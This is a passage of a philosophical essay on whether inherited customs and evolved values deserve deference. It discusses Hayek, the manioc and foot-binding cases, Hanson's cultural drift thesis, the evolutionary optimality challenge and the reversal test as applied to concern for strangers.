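The fourth step comes from Hayek's economics. Suppose a tin mine closes. The price of tin rises, and a manufacturer on another continent who has never heard of the mine starts using less tin. No official had to know about both the mine and the factory. But prices can coordinate people this way only if people generally respect property and keep their contracts, and hardly anyone keeps a contract to help the price system work.

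Hayek also argues that people can't judge their whole tradition from the outside. In his view reason and culture developed together, and a child learns to think by absorbing the rules and language of the people around her. She can use what she has learned to criticise one rule, but she can't put all of it aside and start again.

Hayek's view is much more modest than Spencer's. He says it would be wrong to conclude that whatever rules have evolved must help people survive, and he accepts that reason can criticise and reject traditional morals, as long as it proceeds cautiously and piece by piece. He thinks that understanding cultural evolution shifts the benefit of the doubt to established rules but doesn't prove that they are best.

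Hayek also doesn't defend people's instinctive favouritism toward their own group. He thinks solidarity and altruism evolved in small roving bands and extended only to their members. To trade peacefully with strangers, people had to restrain their hostility to outsiders and also some of their generosity to neighbours. Someone who answered every charitable appeal, for example, would have little time left for the work she does best. Hayek thinks people now have to follow one set of rules in their families and another in the wider economy, and that extending either set to both would destroy the one it doesn't suit.

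Advice to defer to inherited values is ambiguous because those values can conflict. A shopkeeper may have inherited both an instinct to cheat foreigners and a tradition of charging everyone the same price, and he can't defer to both.

### The manioc case

Hayek gave little direct evidence that customs contain knowledge their followers lack. Joseph Henrich gives an example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Many people in the Amazon live on bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in Colombia scrape and grate the roots, wash the pulp to separate the fibre and starch from the liquid, boil the liquid into a drink, and leave the rest for two more days before baking it. By Henrich's account, this takes about a quarter of a woman's day. If they only boiled the roots, enough cyanide would remain to cause goitre and nerve damage over the years, and sometimes to paralyse people's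 legs. But the rest of the procedure looks pointless, because boiling is enough to remove the bitter taste and prevent vomiting and diarrhoea.

A sensible young woman might decide to skip every step after boiling. She would gain several free hours a day, and her family would feel fine. If her son had trouble walking ten years later, she would have no reason to blame the manioc. A less inquisitive neighbour who copied everything her own mother did would have a healthier family. Something similar seems to have happened in Africa, where the Portuguese introduced manioc several centuries ago without the Amazonian methods of preparing it. Chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in parts of the continent.

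So it can be reasonable to follow a custom that nobody can justify. But the manioc case is unusually favourable to tradition because conditions stayed much the same for generations, each family suffered from its own mistakes, and everybody shared the goal of avoiding illness.

Shared aims matter most when we move from techniques to values. A chemist can measure the cyanide in a manioc cake and confirm that the Tukanoan women were right, but she has no test for whether cousins matter more than strangers. The manioc custom helps people get something they already want. A value's long survival suggests at most that holding it is useful for something, such as raising children or keeping a group together. People still have to decide how much they want that and what they would give up for it. In the terms used earlier, Hayek's argument can give a value some authority but no warrant.

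### Old customs that did harm

A custom can survive without helping anybody, because it spreads whenever people copy it. European doctors bled their patients for about two thousand years, which on the whole did more harm than good. Many patients recovered anyway, so the doctors got the credit and students copied them. The harm was hard to notice, as with boiled manioc, but bloodletting probably made too little difference to a country's population for competition between countries to eliminate it.

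Other customs do obvious harm. For most of a thousand years, mothers in China bound their young daughters' feet tightly enough to break the bones. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that no family could safely stop alone, because its daughters might not find husbands. Reformers solved this by persuading parents to pledge together not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In parts of the country, the custom went from almost universal to extinct among young girls in about thirty years.

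Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argued in 2017 that foot-binding kept young girls sitting still at spinning and other handwork, and that it disappeared as factory-made cloth made their work less valuable. If so, Hayek would have been right to suspect that a strange custom had a function. But the household gained this labour by breaking the girl's feet, so discovering the function hardly counts in the custom's favour.

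Hayek measures a group's success by its growth in population and wealth, and whole societies can also achieve this growth by exploiting people. If a kingdom feeds its army with slave labour and conquers its neighbours, its rules about slavery will spread along with its rules about contracts.

Hayek replies that coercive power has rarely created new kinds of cooperation and has often interfered with cultural evolution, which he gives as one reason to examine evolved rules critically. He also stresses that groups grew by attracting outsiders. This suggests that a better test than survival is whether people who were free to leave a society stayed and whether others chose to join. Slavery fails this test because slaves couldn't leave. But anyone who uses the test has already decided, on grounds other than the kingdom's growth, that the slaves' wishes count.

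Selection also favors what worked in the past. A Tukanoan woman who moves to a place where people grow only sweet manioc, which contains much less cyanide, will waste a quarter of her day if she keeps up the full detoxification procedure. Hayek makes this point about instincts, which he thinks suit small bands better than modern societies. It applies to customs too, since a rule that suited a farming village with high child mortality may not suit a city with hospitals. And if Robin Hanson is right that competition no longer weeds out bad customs as it used to, newer customs deserve less trust than old ones.

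Defenders of tradition can accept all this and still recommend caution. Suppose a village has 20 customs that nobody can explain, and each takes a family one day of work a year. Eighteen are useless, but each of the other two prevents an illness that would make the family lose 30 days of work a year. A family that drops all 20 customs saves 20 days and loses 60, so keeping them all is better than dropping them all, even though 90 per cent are useless. It would be better still to drop one at a time and watch what happens, which is more or less what Hayek recommends.

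But suppose one of the useless customs takes 50 days a year from a family's daughters instead of one. Keeping all the customs now takes 69 days, more than the 60 that the two good ones save. The villagers can also easily see which custom to reconsider first. The case for deference is therefore good when a custom imposes little burden and its effects are obscure, but much weaker when somebody is plainly suffering from it.

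### Hayek as a reformer

*The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual* recommends *The Fatal Conceit* as a plea for intellectual modesty but finds that the book gives little clear advice on how to act. *Hayek and the Forces of History* describes a related criticism, made by many scholars, that Hayek seems to leave people passive in the face of cultural evolution, although he does allow some use of reason.

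Hayek himself was willing to redesign institutions. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* he proposed a constitution with two elected assemblies, one to run the government and one to make general rules of conduct. People would vote for the rule-making assembly once in their lives, at 45, and choose members their own age. Members would serve for 15 years and could not stand again, so they would have no reason to please a party or an interest group. Outside emergencies, the government could coerce people only under general rules not aimed at particular persons or groups. Hayek wrote that such a constitution would make "all socialist measures for redistribution impossible".

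But governments that redistribute income are also products of a long history, and many have lasted for generations. Hayek says representative institutions took a wrong turn when they gave the same assembly the power to govern and to make law. But he needs a standard other than survival to call any development a wrong turn.

Hayek has several replies. He does not propose that countries with well-established constitutions replace them, and he thinks his model constitution would be most useful where no such tradition exists. He also holds that government always involves design, but he opposes giving anyone the power to direct how society develops within the framework that government provides. Finally, he regards his dispute with socialists as mainly factual. Hayek admits that if central planning could produce as much as markets do, people might be obliged to distribute incomes according to moral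 principles. He rejects central planning because he thinks planners could never gather enough knowledge and the attempt would impoverish or kill much of humanity.

These replies make his position more consistent, but they also show his standards. He prefers a framework that protects individual freedom, and he objects to socialism because people would starve. He could say that he learned these standards from his own tradition and was using one part of it to correct another. British abolitionists did this when they appealed to Christianity and to English liberty. But Christians had owned slaves for centuries, and English law had long protected slave ownership in the colonies. The abolitionists inherited both sides of the argument, so they had to decide which side should prevail.

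### The evolutionary heuristic

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), Bostrom and Anders Sandberg offer a more precise way to decide when to trust an evolved trait. They had in mind drugs and genetic changes that might improve people's bodies or minds, but the method also works for evolved values. It starts with a question they call the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a change would be such an improvement, why haven't people already evolved that way? *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021), an updated version by Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, compares this to G. K. Chesterton's advice that a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road should find out why it is there before removing it.

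If nobody can answer the challenge, Bostrom and colleagues recommend great caution. They describe three kinds of good answer.

Some evolutionary trade-offs have changed. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of a person's weight but uses about 20 per cent of their energy. When food was scarce, a brain that used more energy would have been dangerous, but many people today would happily burn extra calories to think better. Plentiful food doesn't show that people could safely take a drug that reduces their need for sleep, though, because sleep does more than save energy and scientists don't fully understand what else it does.

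*People want something other than fitness.* Evolution didn't give people an easy way to switch off their fertility, because that would have lowered their fitness. Contraceptives are still useful to people who don't want more children. But anyone who proposes a change that helps people while lowering their fitness should be able to say how it lowers fitness and why that is acceptable. Otherwise, the change might have a serious side effect that no one has identified. Scientists once engineered mice to have better memories, and the mice also turned out to be more sensitive to pain.

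*Evolution could not make some improvements.* No animal can grow a titanium skeleton, for example. Selection can also get stuck when every small step makes things worse. People might be better off with no appendix, but a smaller one gets infected more easily, so selection can't gradually shrink it away. Other improvements, like the disposition to worry about babies, are possible but can take hundreds of generations to spread.

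Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected in 2011 that this method assumes evolution produces the best possible designs. Bostrom and colleagues reply that they are looking for the places where it doesn't. Overestimating evolution will mainly cause false alarms, so people can be more confident in a proposed change that still passes. They don't think passing proves a change is safe, and they would still want clinical trials.

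A more serious difficulty is that people can easily invent evolutionary explanations, as Gould and Lewontin complained about the bluebirds. Someone who already wants to change a trait can usually think of a reason why evolution missed the improvement. Bostrom and colleagues say that people should consider every plausible explanation and, if some count for the change and others against it, weigh how likely each one is. This helps only if people are honest about the explanations they don't like.

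### Should people be less partial?

Suppose someone invents a drug that makes people care less about whether others belong to their group. Why didn't humans evolve that way already?

One possible answer is that the trade-offs have changed. In a small band, most of the people someone could help were relatives or would be around to return the favour, while a stranger might be scouting for a raid. Today people buy food from strangers, work with them and get blood from them in hospitals, and courts can punish a stranger who cheats. Suspicion of outsiders therefore does more harm and gives less protection than it used to. But this depends on where people live. Where the police take bribes and the courts don't work, a woman may have nobody to rely on except her cousins, and she would be unwise to take the drug.

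The difference between fitness and what people value could also explain why selection would have opposed impartiality, even if impartiality does more good overall. Bostrom and Sandberg discuss a close parallel, a drug that increases compassion. A very compassionate person in the distant past might have spared enemies who later came back, or given food to people who would never repay her. This would have lowered her own fitness, but it was good for the people she spared and fed.

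However, this answer assumes that the good of outsiders counts. Bostrom and Sandberg's list of traits that may be good for society includes extended altruism and a lack of racial prejudice. They offer the list only as an illustration and say that people can use the method with other lists. A nationalist who put loyalty at the top of his list would reject the drug on the same evidence. The method helps people predict what a change will do, but they have to decide for themselves what is worth having.

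Limits on evolution provide part of an answer too. Evolution could have made people more impartial, since the Australian twin study suggests that they inherit different degrees of impartiality. But selection may have been stuck, like countries in an arms race, because a tribe that became more impartial alone could be wiped out. People can sign a treaty and change together, which genes can't do. Selection has also had little time since farming began roughly 10,000 years, or 400 generations, ago. If impartial people had made up 1 per cent of the population then and had a 0.1 per cent reproductive advantage in each generation since, they would now make up about 1.5 per cent.

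Together these answers make a fairly good case for reducing hostility to outsiders, at least where institutions protect people who trust strangers, but a weaker one for reducing parents' favouritism toward their own children. Babies are as helpless as ever and still need particular adults who will get up for them at night. Someone who wants parents to be impartial has to explain who would do this instead.

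The kibbutzim, Israel's collective farms, tried something like this in the twentieth century. In most of them, children slept in separate houses with others their own age and saw their parents for a few hours a day. In a 1994 study of about 50 kibbutz infants, Avi Sagi and colleagues reported that 48 per cent of those who slept in these houses were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 80 per cent of those who slept at home. The study was small, but parents had been pressing for change for decades, and by the end of the 1990s nearly every kibbutz had moved its children home to sleep.

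## What follows if selection on culture has weakened

An old custom deserves some trust because it has survived competition. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that this competition has nearly stopped for people's deepest norms. In *Our Big Oops* he compares humanity to a driver on a winding road. She stays on the road if the car is slow enough, the bends are gentle enough, and she can see and steer well enough. If enough of these conditions worsen together, she should expect to crash. Hanson thinks cultures are now in that position, and he calls the result *cultural drift*.

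### Four quantities

Hanson's argument depends on how much cultures vary, how strongly selection acts on them, how fast their surroundings change, and how fast their norms change from within. He compares 1700 with today in the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*.

| | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | One or two hundred national cultures, whose elites largely share a single culture |
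| Selection | Famine, war and disease often destroy a culture that goes wrong | Rich and peaceful cultures hardly ever die |
| Change in surroundings | The world economy doubles in about 1,000 years | It doubles in less than 20 years |
| Change from within | People try to live as their parents did | Activists and youth movements change norms on purpose |

National governments caused much of the loss of variety. Hanson says France was a collection of peasant cultures until the late nineteenth century, when the state imposed a common language, common measures and a single market. He accepts that people still eat different food and celebrate different holidays, but these differences hardly affect which groups grow. Star Trek fans and Star Wars fans, for example, live in much the same way, so neither group is likely to outlast the other unless one stops having children.

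Hanson dates the deliberate pursuit of new norms to about 1900, when artists and intellectuals began to seek change for its own sake and high schools brought teenagers together for long enough to form their own culture. He thinks youth movements follow cues that have little to do with whether their society will last, so the changes they make are close to random with respect to survival. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, he adds that modern people prefer abstract principles to specific rituals, and that principles are harder to copy. A child can imitate a ritual exactly but has to infer a principle like fairness from what adults do, and another child may infer a slightly different one.

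A simple model with invented numbers shows how the four quantities interact. Suppose that in each generation 5 per cent of the villages with good marriage customs adopt bad ones, and that well-run neighbours then take over half of the villages with bad customs. The proportion of villages with bad customs settles at about 5 per cent. If neighbours take over only 2 per cent of them per generation, the proportion rises to about 71 per cent. If new technology and new ideas also raise the failure rate from 5 to 20 per cent, the proportion rises to about 91 per cent. If the whole world shares one culture, it has no neighbours that could take it over, and at a failure rate of 20 per cent it will probably have adopted bad customs within four generations.

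In the model, nobody repairs a bad custom on purpose, and every failure is an accident. Hanson's critics dispute the first assumption, and Hanson himself expects some drift to be predictable. He thinks selection once turned foragers into farmers who worked harder, prayed more and had more children. Now that selection has weakened, their descendants may be returning to foragers' habits, with more travel, leisure and promiscuity, and less religion and self-control.

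### What only a whole culture can test

Hanson accepts that the modern world is better than any earlier one at finding out what works, but only for practices that a person or a company can vary alone. A bakery can try a new oven, and if the bread burns, the bakery loses some money and others learn to avoid the oven. Nobody can test a norm this way if everyone around them enforces it. Hanson's example is paying organ donors, which only Iran allows. A hospital elsewhere can't try paying donors to see whether it saves lives.

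Hanson compares such norms to the features that all members of a species must share to breed with each other. These features can't vary much within a species, so they improve mainly when some species flourish and others die out. He says that more of today's life descends from species in small, fragmented habitats, like reefs and rivers, than from those in large open ones, and that industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few big ones. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says that most innovation in industry comes from good companies replacing bad ones rather than from companies getting better. On this view, large units spread new gadgets well but are bad at improving their own basic rules.

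The comparison makes it plausible that variety matters, but Hanson gives no figure for how much. Cultures can also copy traits from each other more easily than species can. Iran's neighbours, for example, could adopt its organ market if it worked well enough, without any country having to collapse. How worrying the loss of variety is therefore depends on how often societies copy norms because the norms work, rather than because rich and admired people hold them. Hanson thinks it is mostly the latter.

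### Falling fertility

Hanson's main evidence is the fall in birth rates. In *World Population Prospects 2024*, the United Nations put world fertility at 2.25 children per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990 and about 5 in the 1960s. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, and more than half of all countries had rates below that. South Korea's statistics office reported a rate of 0.75 for 2024. The United Nations expected the world's population to peak in the 2080s at about 10.3 billion and then slowly decline.

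Animals with plenty of food and little disease normally multiply, so Hanson regards a shrinking population in a time of plenty as a clear sign of maladaptive norms. He blames roughly half a dozen cultural trends, including later parenthood and the expectation that parents give each child a lot of attention. He found it suspicious that so many norms had simultaneously shifted against having children, so he asked whether the process that used to correct norms had broken down.

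The figures show that people in many countries follow norms that leave them with too few children to replace themselves, but it is harder to show that weak selection is the reason. Contraception and better jobs for women could have lowered birth rates in very different cultures. Patterson's *A Cultural Evolutionary Approach to Modernity* describes another explanation, the *kin-influence hypothesis*, which holds that as economies grow, people hear less from relatives and more from everyone else, and that this speeds up a decline in fertility that has already begun. The timing is also a problem for Hanson, because fertility in France began to fall in the late eighteenth century, about a hundred years before he thinks the French had a common culture.

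Hanson could answer that it doesn't matter what started the decline in fertility. If a village in 1700 had stopped having children, its neighbours would soon have farmed its land, whereas South Korea is still rich, safe and widely imitated despite its low fertility. This is a good reply, but it narrows his claim, because weak selection would explain why low fertility has lasted, not why it began. One trend, even a huge one, can't show that norms in general are getting worse. Hanson also mentions rising mental illness, drug addiction and over-regulation, but doesn't show that these reduce a society's chance of surviving.

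More boldly, he expects population, the economy and then innovation to decline, until insular religious groups with large families replace the present civilisation. The Amish, a Protestant group who limit their use of modern technology, number about 400,000 and have been doubling every 20 years. At that rate there would be about 410 million of them in 200 years and 13 billion in 300. If everyone else averaged 1.5 children per woman, today's 8 billion would shrink to roughly 760 million in seven generations, or about 200 years, and the Amish would make up about a third of humanity. Hanson points out that Christians doubled this fast for three centuries in the Roman Empire. But much of that growth came from converting pagans, and the Amish seldom convert anyone.

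In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Hanson's interviewer calls the step from falling population to falling innovation the weakest part of the argument. Hanson relies on models by economists such as Charles Jones, in which fewer people have fewer new ideas, but Jones says his results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose work on cultural evolution Hanson draws on, think universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

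The interviewer also suggests that large religious families could keep supplying liberal cities with people, as they have for generations. Hanson thinks this works only while the cities are big and attractive. Someone who left the Amish after the rest of civilisation had shrunk would have no thriving city to join.

### Whether "drift" is the right word

Some critics accept that low fertility is maladaptive for people but deny that selection has weakened. *The demographic transition revisited* (2024), a post on a blog about memes (units of culture that people copy from each other), argues that memes compete with genes for people's time and energy. When people learned mostly from their parents, a meme that prevented them from having children would soon run out of people to copy it. Now that people learn mostly from strangers, such a meme can spread like an infection. A childless celebrity may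 have millions of imitators, and more time to reach them than if she had children to look after. Biologists use "drift" for change without selection, so on this view it is the wrong word for norms that are selected for how well they spread.

Hanson says he means "drift" in its ordinary sense, as when a leaf drifts on a stream. He accepts that people select which norms to copy, mainly by imitating those with high status. But he argues that the signs of status no longer reflect what helps a society last.

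That answers the complaint about vocabulary, but the critics' theory has different practical implications. More cultures and harsher competition should help if norms have simply wandered. But if norms spread like infections, a thousand new cultures would adopt the same ones unless they also cut themselves off. The Amish fit the second theory well, since they combine large families with strict limits on contact with outsiders. Hanson also stresses insularity, so his account and the critics' may be closer than the argument over the word suggests.

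### Whether argument can do the work of selection

A people once had to die out before others could learn that its farming methods were bad. Scientists can now breed better crops and test vaccines, so perhaps societies can also discover and correct bad norms without anyone dying. Hanson (2024), in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, replies that reason isn't the main driver of the rapid change in norms. He also points to China, whose government knows fertility is too low and has more power over its citizens than most, but hasn't acted on the scale he thinks would solve the problem.

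British abolition suggests that Hanson is too pessimistic about argument. Petitioners and pamphleteers helped change a centuries-old norm without waiting for slave-owning countries to collapse. But they were trying to make Britain more just, not to make it last longer, so their success gives no assurance that norms changed by argument will be adaptive, which is Hanson's worry.

Science has a similar limit. Researchers can find out which policies raise the birth rate, but people still have to want a higher birth rate more than what they would have to give up for it.

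### Whether maladaptive norms are bad

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace a liberal culture that has too few children, cultural selection has worked as it always has. The paper also notes that the losses Hanson fears, such as less innovation and less freedom, are losses mainly by the standards of the culture he claims to view from outside.

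Hanson accepts much of this in his reply. He says people who like their culture should want to prevent its replacement, as Romans who loved Rome should have wanted to prevent its fall. He says the outside view helps people who like their culture see the threat. He also thinks the collapse of a culture shared by most of the world would do widespread damage.

So Hanson claims that a culture can't achieve anything in the long run if it no longer exists, which differs from Spencer's mistake of treating survival as proof of worth. Someone who values open inquiry then has a reason to want a culture that both practises it and lasts. But if the only version of her culture that could last had given up open inquiry, she would have no reason to prefer it to the Amish. A person could also reasonably choose a few good centuries over many bad ones.

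A norm is not necessarily bad just because it arose without selection. A European in 1500 would have been horrified to see women vote, but few people today think he would have been right.

### Restoring selection or replacing it

Hanson sees two kinds of remedy. People could restore the conditions in which selection used to work, or they could make changes so large that something else directs culture, which he calls an "end of culture".

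Bringing back poverty, war and disease might restore selection, but it would do terrible harm. Dividing the world into many insular groups would restore variety, but the groups would trade less and learn less from each other. Hanson suggests subsidising new cults, perhaps a hundred times as many as people start now, because very few cults turn into lasting communities with large families. He also lists letting markets run more of life, including parenthood. If companies could raise children and sell them at 18, he says, they would raise a lot of children. He acknowledges that the law calls this slavery and that most people would hate it. Such companies might well raise the birth rate, but hardly anyone would say they had repaired the culture, because people want more from a culture than adaptiveness.

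Hanson's interviewer found it eerie that every remedy seemed blocked, and wondered whether some hostile force was responsible. Hanson attributes it to accident. A simpler explanation is that people reject these remedies because adopting them would mean giving up the things that made the culture seem worth saving.

Hanson has since concluded that the most promising approach is to replace accidental variation and selection with deliberate steering. This would require people to learn how to manage cultures, to build governments that achieve the goals they are given, and to value adaptiveness more. He would start with companies, whose owners could make a lot of money by keeping the company's culture from decaying. This may be hard. Jim Rutt, a former executive who interviewed Hanson on The Jim Rutt Show, guessed that about a third of attempts to turn around a failing company succeed, and Hanson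 suspected that some of those successes weren't real.

For government, Hanson favours *futarchy*, a system he invented in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. Few voters would make large sacrifices to "prevent cultural drift", so he wants to give the government a goal that people could treat as sacred and that a declining civilisation couldn't reach. His examples are getting a million people to live in space as soon as possible and ending death from ageing. "Preserve nature" wouldn't work, because a society can preserve nature while it declines.

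A goal like this is a stand-in for adaptiveness, as sweetness was for nourishment, and it could fail in the same way. A government might get its million people into space by taxing everyone else so heavily that they had even fewer children. Hanson could reply that traders in betting markets would foresee the resulting decline, but they would have a reason to factor it into their bets only if it delayed the launch.

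### From respect for selection to deliberate choice

Hanson's alarm may seem odd, because he had earlier accepted that his descendants' values would change. In a reply to Alexander's essay on Moloch, he wrote that evolution would keep changing his descendants, including their values where necessary, and that he found modest changes of this kind good enough. He wouldn't think it a terrible future, for instance, if people came to communicate by text and lost most of their interest in music. He even expects some distant descendants to value reproduction directly.

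The two positions are consistent because Hanson objects only to changes that selection doesn't check. If people lose interest in music because those who communicate by text do better, competition has favoured the new taste. But if they stop having children because long degrees carry prestige, nothing has tested whether a society can live that way for long.

This also explains how someone who respects selection can recommend deliberate choice. Hayek's advice to defer to tradition assumes that competition has already removed many of the worst rules. If competition stopped doing this a century ago, a norm that became popular in 1970 hasn't been tested that way, and leaving it alone means trusting to chance. Bringing back the old competition would kill many people, so Hanson wants people to do deliberately some of the selecting that competition used to do by killing off cultures.

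Hanson's planners would ask which values would help a culture last, not which are true or which people would endorse after reflection. He values open inquiry more than any other part of modern culture, but he is wary of making it part of the government's goal, because each extra condition makes collapse harder to prevent and people would disagree about which conditions to add. He would rather bet that a government trying to save the present civilisation will leave open inquiry alone.

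Hanson admits that people would notice the steering. A futarchy might tax some habits for cultural reasons or get citizens to watch particular films, and many Westerners believe that only they should direct their own values. He suggests that conservative societies, whose members mind being pushed less, might be better places to try it.

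## Whether deliberate choice is worse than leaving values to selection

Many people would dislike Hanson's steering even if it worked. Suppose children in one town become kinder to foreigners because a new factory happens to bring foreign families there, while children in another town become equally kind because the council planned lessons to teach kindness to foreigners. Hardly anyone would complain about the first town, but some people would feel uneasy about the second.

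The *parity argument* is meant to show that this unease isn't enough to condemn the council:

1. Something will shape people's values, whatever anyone decides.
2. If nobody shapes them on purpose, unguided forces such as selection, imitation and accident will.
3. Unguided forces have no special claim to do this.
4. Taking over a job from something that has no special claim to it isn't wrong in itself.
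5. So shaping people's values isn't wrong merely because someone does it on purpose.

Choosing values deliberately isn't wrong merely because it replaces selection, but it can be wrong for other reasons. Farmers needn't accept where a river naturally floods, so they may dig channels, but that doesn't entitle one of them to send the water onto his neighbour's land. Similarly, the council could be the wrong body to choose children's values, or it could use an unacceptable method, such as drugging the school milk.

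A follower of Hayek might dispute the third premise, because customs that survived competition may contain useful knowledge. But someone who chooses values can take this into account by being careful with particular customs. The fourth premise is more doubtful, since doing something on purpose might be wrong for reasons unrelated to what would have happened otherwise.

### Wilson's two dilemmas

In *On Human Nature* (1978), Wilson described two dilemmas that he thought people would face once they accepted that their minds had evolved by natural selection.

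Wilson's first point is that humans have no purpose beyond those their genetic history gave them. He thought that religions and political creeds had supplied larger goals, but that people were losing faith in these as they came to see beliefs as aids to survival. A society might avoid nuclear war, solve its energy problems and feed everyone, and its members would still have to ask what to do next. He advised people to look for a new morality by studying human nature.

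That leads to the second dilemma, because human nature doesn't give a single answer. Wilson believed that the brain contains inborn "censors and motivators" that influence people's moral premises without their noticing. As in *Sociobiology*, he thought this was true of philosophers too. John Rawls started from equal liberties and defended a fairly equal distribution of wealth, while Robert Nozick started from individual rights and defended a minimal state. Wilson traced both starting points to emotion.

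These motives can also conflict within one person. A judge whose nephew appears in her court may feel both loyalty and a sense of fairness, and she can't act on both. Wilson concluded that people will have to decide which motives to follow and which to restrain. He called this a shift from "automatic control" to "precise steering".

DeNicola (1980), in *Sociobiology and Religion*, compared this picture to an aircraft on autopilot with a manual override, and asked who could be in the pilot's seat. This is close to Street's point that people can test evolved values only against other evolved values. Biology can give them more information, but not a new ability to evaluate it. DeNicola notes that Wilson accepted that the choice was circular.

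The judge can still choose despite the circularity. She can use her sense of fairness to restrain her loyalty even though selection gave her both, and she will probably do it better if she knows how easily people overlook their own favouritism. But her choice still relies on human nature, and another judge with the same knowledge might put loyalty first. Wilson's dilemmas therefore support the parity argument but don't settle what anyone should choose. If the judge makes no decision, she will act on whichever motive happens to be stronger, and its strength is no evidence that she should act on it.

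### Skinner on accidental design

A boy screams in a shop, and his embarrassed mother buys him sweets to quiet him. He screams more often after that. She has unintentionally trained him to scream.

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner, known for shaping the behaviour of pigeons and rats with rewards, argued in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971) that cultures train everyone in a similar way, because human behaviour also depends on its consequences. He thought that accidents had produced most human achievements but also had bad results, and that a practice is no better for being unplanned. According to a magazine profile, *Skinner's utopia*, he believed that outside influences already control everyone, some of them haphazard and others arranged by careless or evil people.

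Skinner thought nobody could avoid the issue by being permissive. If a teacher refuses to control her pupils, their classmates, parents and television will still influence them. He wanted people to design cultures that would survive, mainly by making the distant effects of behaviour matter sooner. For instance, a government might tax coal today because the people who burn it may be dead before its worst effects arrive.

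Skinner doubted that anyone could yet design a whole culture, and recommended improving its practices piecemeal. B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 4* (2021) also quotes him admitting that people who judge a cultural invention in advance are guessing.

The linguist Noam Chomsky (1971) replied that Skinner's science supported no particular kind of society. He also asked how anyone could object to harsh controls that kept a culture alive if freedom and dignity were only outdated beliefs.

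This is a serious problem for Skinner, because he made survival his standard and gave up the ideas people normally use to limit what others may do to them. But the parity argument doesn't depend on Skinner's view of freedom. The mother trained her son by accident whether or not he has free will, and she can reasonably decide to train him differently. She can also believe his dignity rules out some methods.

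### Carlsmith on leaving the future to nature

Carlsmith asks what would happen if people declined to influence the values of future generations. Assuming there will be future generations, their values would then depend on processes without an agent, like chance and natural selection, and on anyone who hadn't declined.

Carlsmith gives two reasons for not always leaving the matter to nature. The first is that nature is indifferent to suffering, as smallpox and dementia show. He has a lot of sympathy for this argument, but he doesn't rely on it completely, because he worries that it encourages people to feel alienated from nature.

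His second reason is that people are part of nature. If a mother decides to teach her daughter kindness, her decision is a natural event, and so is a decision to teach her nothing. Someone who thinks that nature's course is sacred therefore has no reason to prefer that she teach her nothing. The physiologist Hudson Hoagland had described a similar continuity in *Science and the New Humanism* (1964), where he pointed out that natural selection, which has no purposes, produced people who do.

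By itself, this second argument shows only that people can't separate good influences from bad ones by asking which are natural, since a dictator's decisions are natural events too. Carlsmith doesn't claim more than that. He thinks it can be wise to let nature or other people take the lead, and he wants humanity to become much wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice about its long-term future.

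### The reversal test

Someone could accept that unguided forces have no special claim to shape values and still feel that people should leave their present values alone. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) offer a way to check whether this preference is just *status quo bias*, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the current state of affairs.

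Psychologists and economists have found a lot of evidence for this bias. In one study that Bostrom and Ord describe, researchers asked two groups of Californians to choose among six combinations of price and reliability for their electricity. In the group that already had reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep what they had, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent preferred what they had, and only 5.8 per cent wanted the reliable service.

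Bostrom and Ord's main example is a safe treatment that would make people more intelligent. Many people think its overall consequences would be bad, and most of them would also think it bad to make everyone less intelligent. This commits them to the view that the present level is better than any slightly higher or lower one. But a quantity like intelligence can take many values, and few of them can be best in this sense, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans were at one of them. The reversal test therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who rejects changes in both directions. If they can't explain why the present level is best, they are probably biased.

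The same test applies to concern for strangers. Suppose the average person gives a stranger's interests a tenth of the weight she gives a neighbour's. A reformer wants to raise this to a fifth, and his opponent says that would make things worse. If the opponent also denies that lowering it to a twentieth would make things better, she has to explain why a tenth is the right weight.

She might say that evolution found the best level, as it probably did for the size of the human heart. Bostrom and Ord reply that circumstances have changed, and that what helped our ancestors reproduce isn't always good for the people who inherit it, let alone for strangers. Bostrom and Sandberg give much the same reply to the evolutionary optimality challenge.

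*She might instead point to the disruption that changing would cause.* Americans might be better off with metric units and still be right not to switch, because switching would be so expensive. In a country where people borrow money from their cousins and leave their children with their aunts, many families would suffer if relatives became less devoted before banks and nurseries took over. This is a good reason to change slowly but a weaker reason never to change, since the disruption would happen once and the benefits could last.

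Or she might say that the change is too risky. People who care more about strangers might neglect their own children, or be easier for enemies to exploit. But they might also start fewer wars. Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty counts against a change only if expected losses exceed expected gains.

They also describe a *double reversal test*, which takes such drawbacks and risks into account. In our example, suppose a chemical leaks into the water supply and halves people's concern for strangers, from a tenth to a twentieth. Everyone then takes a safe treatment that permanently doubles it, bringing it back to a tenth. Years later the chemical disappears, and concern for strangers starts rising toward a fifth. If people shouldn't put the chemical back to prevent this, it is hard to see why they shouldn't have taken the treatment even without the leak.

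This test is less decisive for concern for strangers than for intelligence. Almost nobody would poison the water to keep people less intelligent. But a father who thinks that parents have begun to neglect their children might sincerely want to undo the treatment, and he would then pass the test. People have limited time and money, so more concern for strangers can mean less for family, and the best level probably lies somewhere between none and complete impartiality. That doesn't make the present level likely to be the best one. The level also differs between countries, and in Britain it was presumably lower in 1750, when most people put up with slavery. Anyone who claims that the existing level is always best needs to explain why the best level would vary with it.

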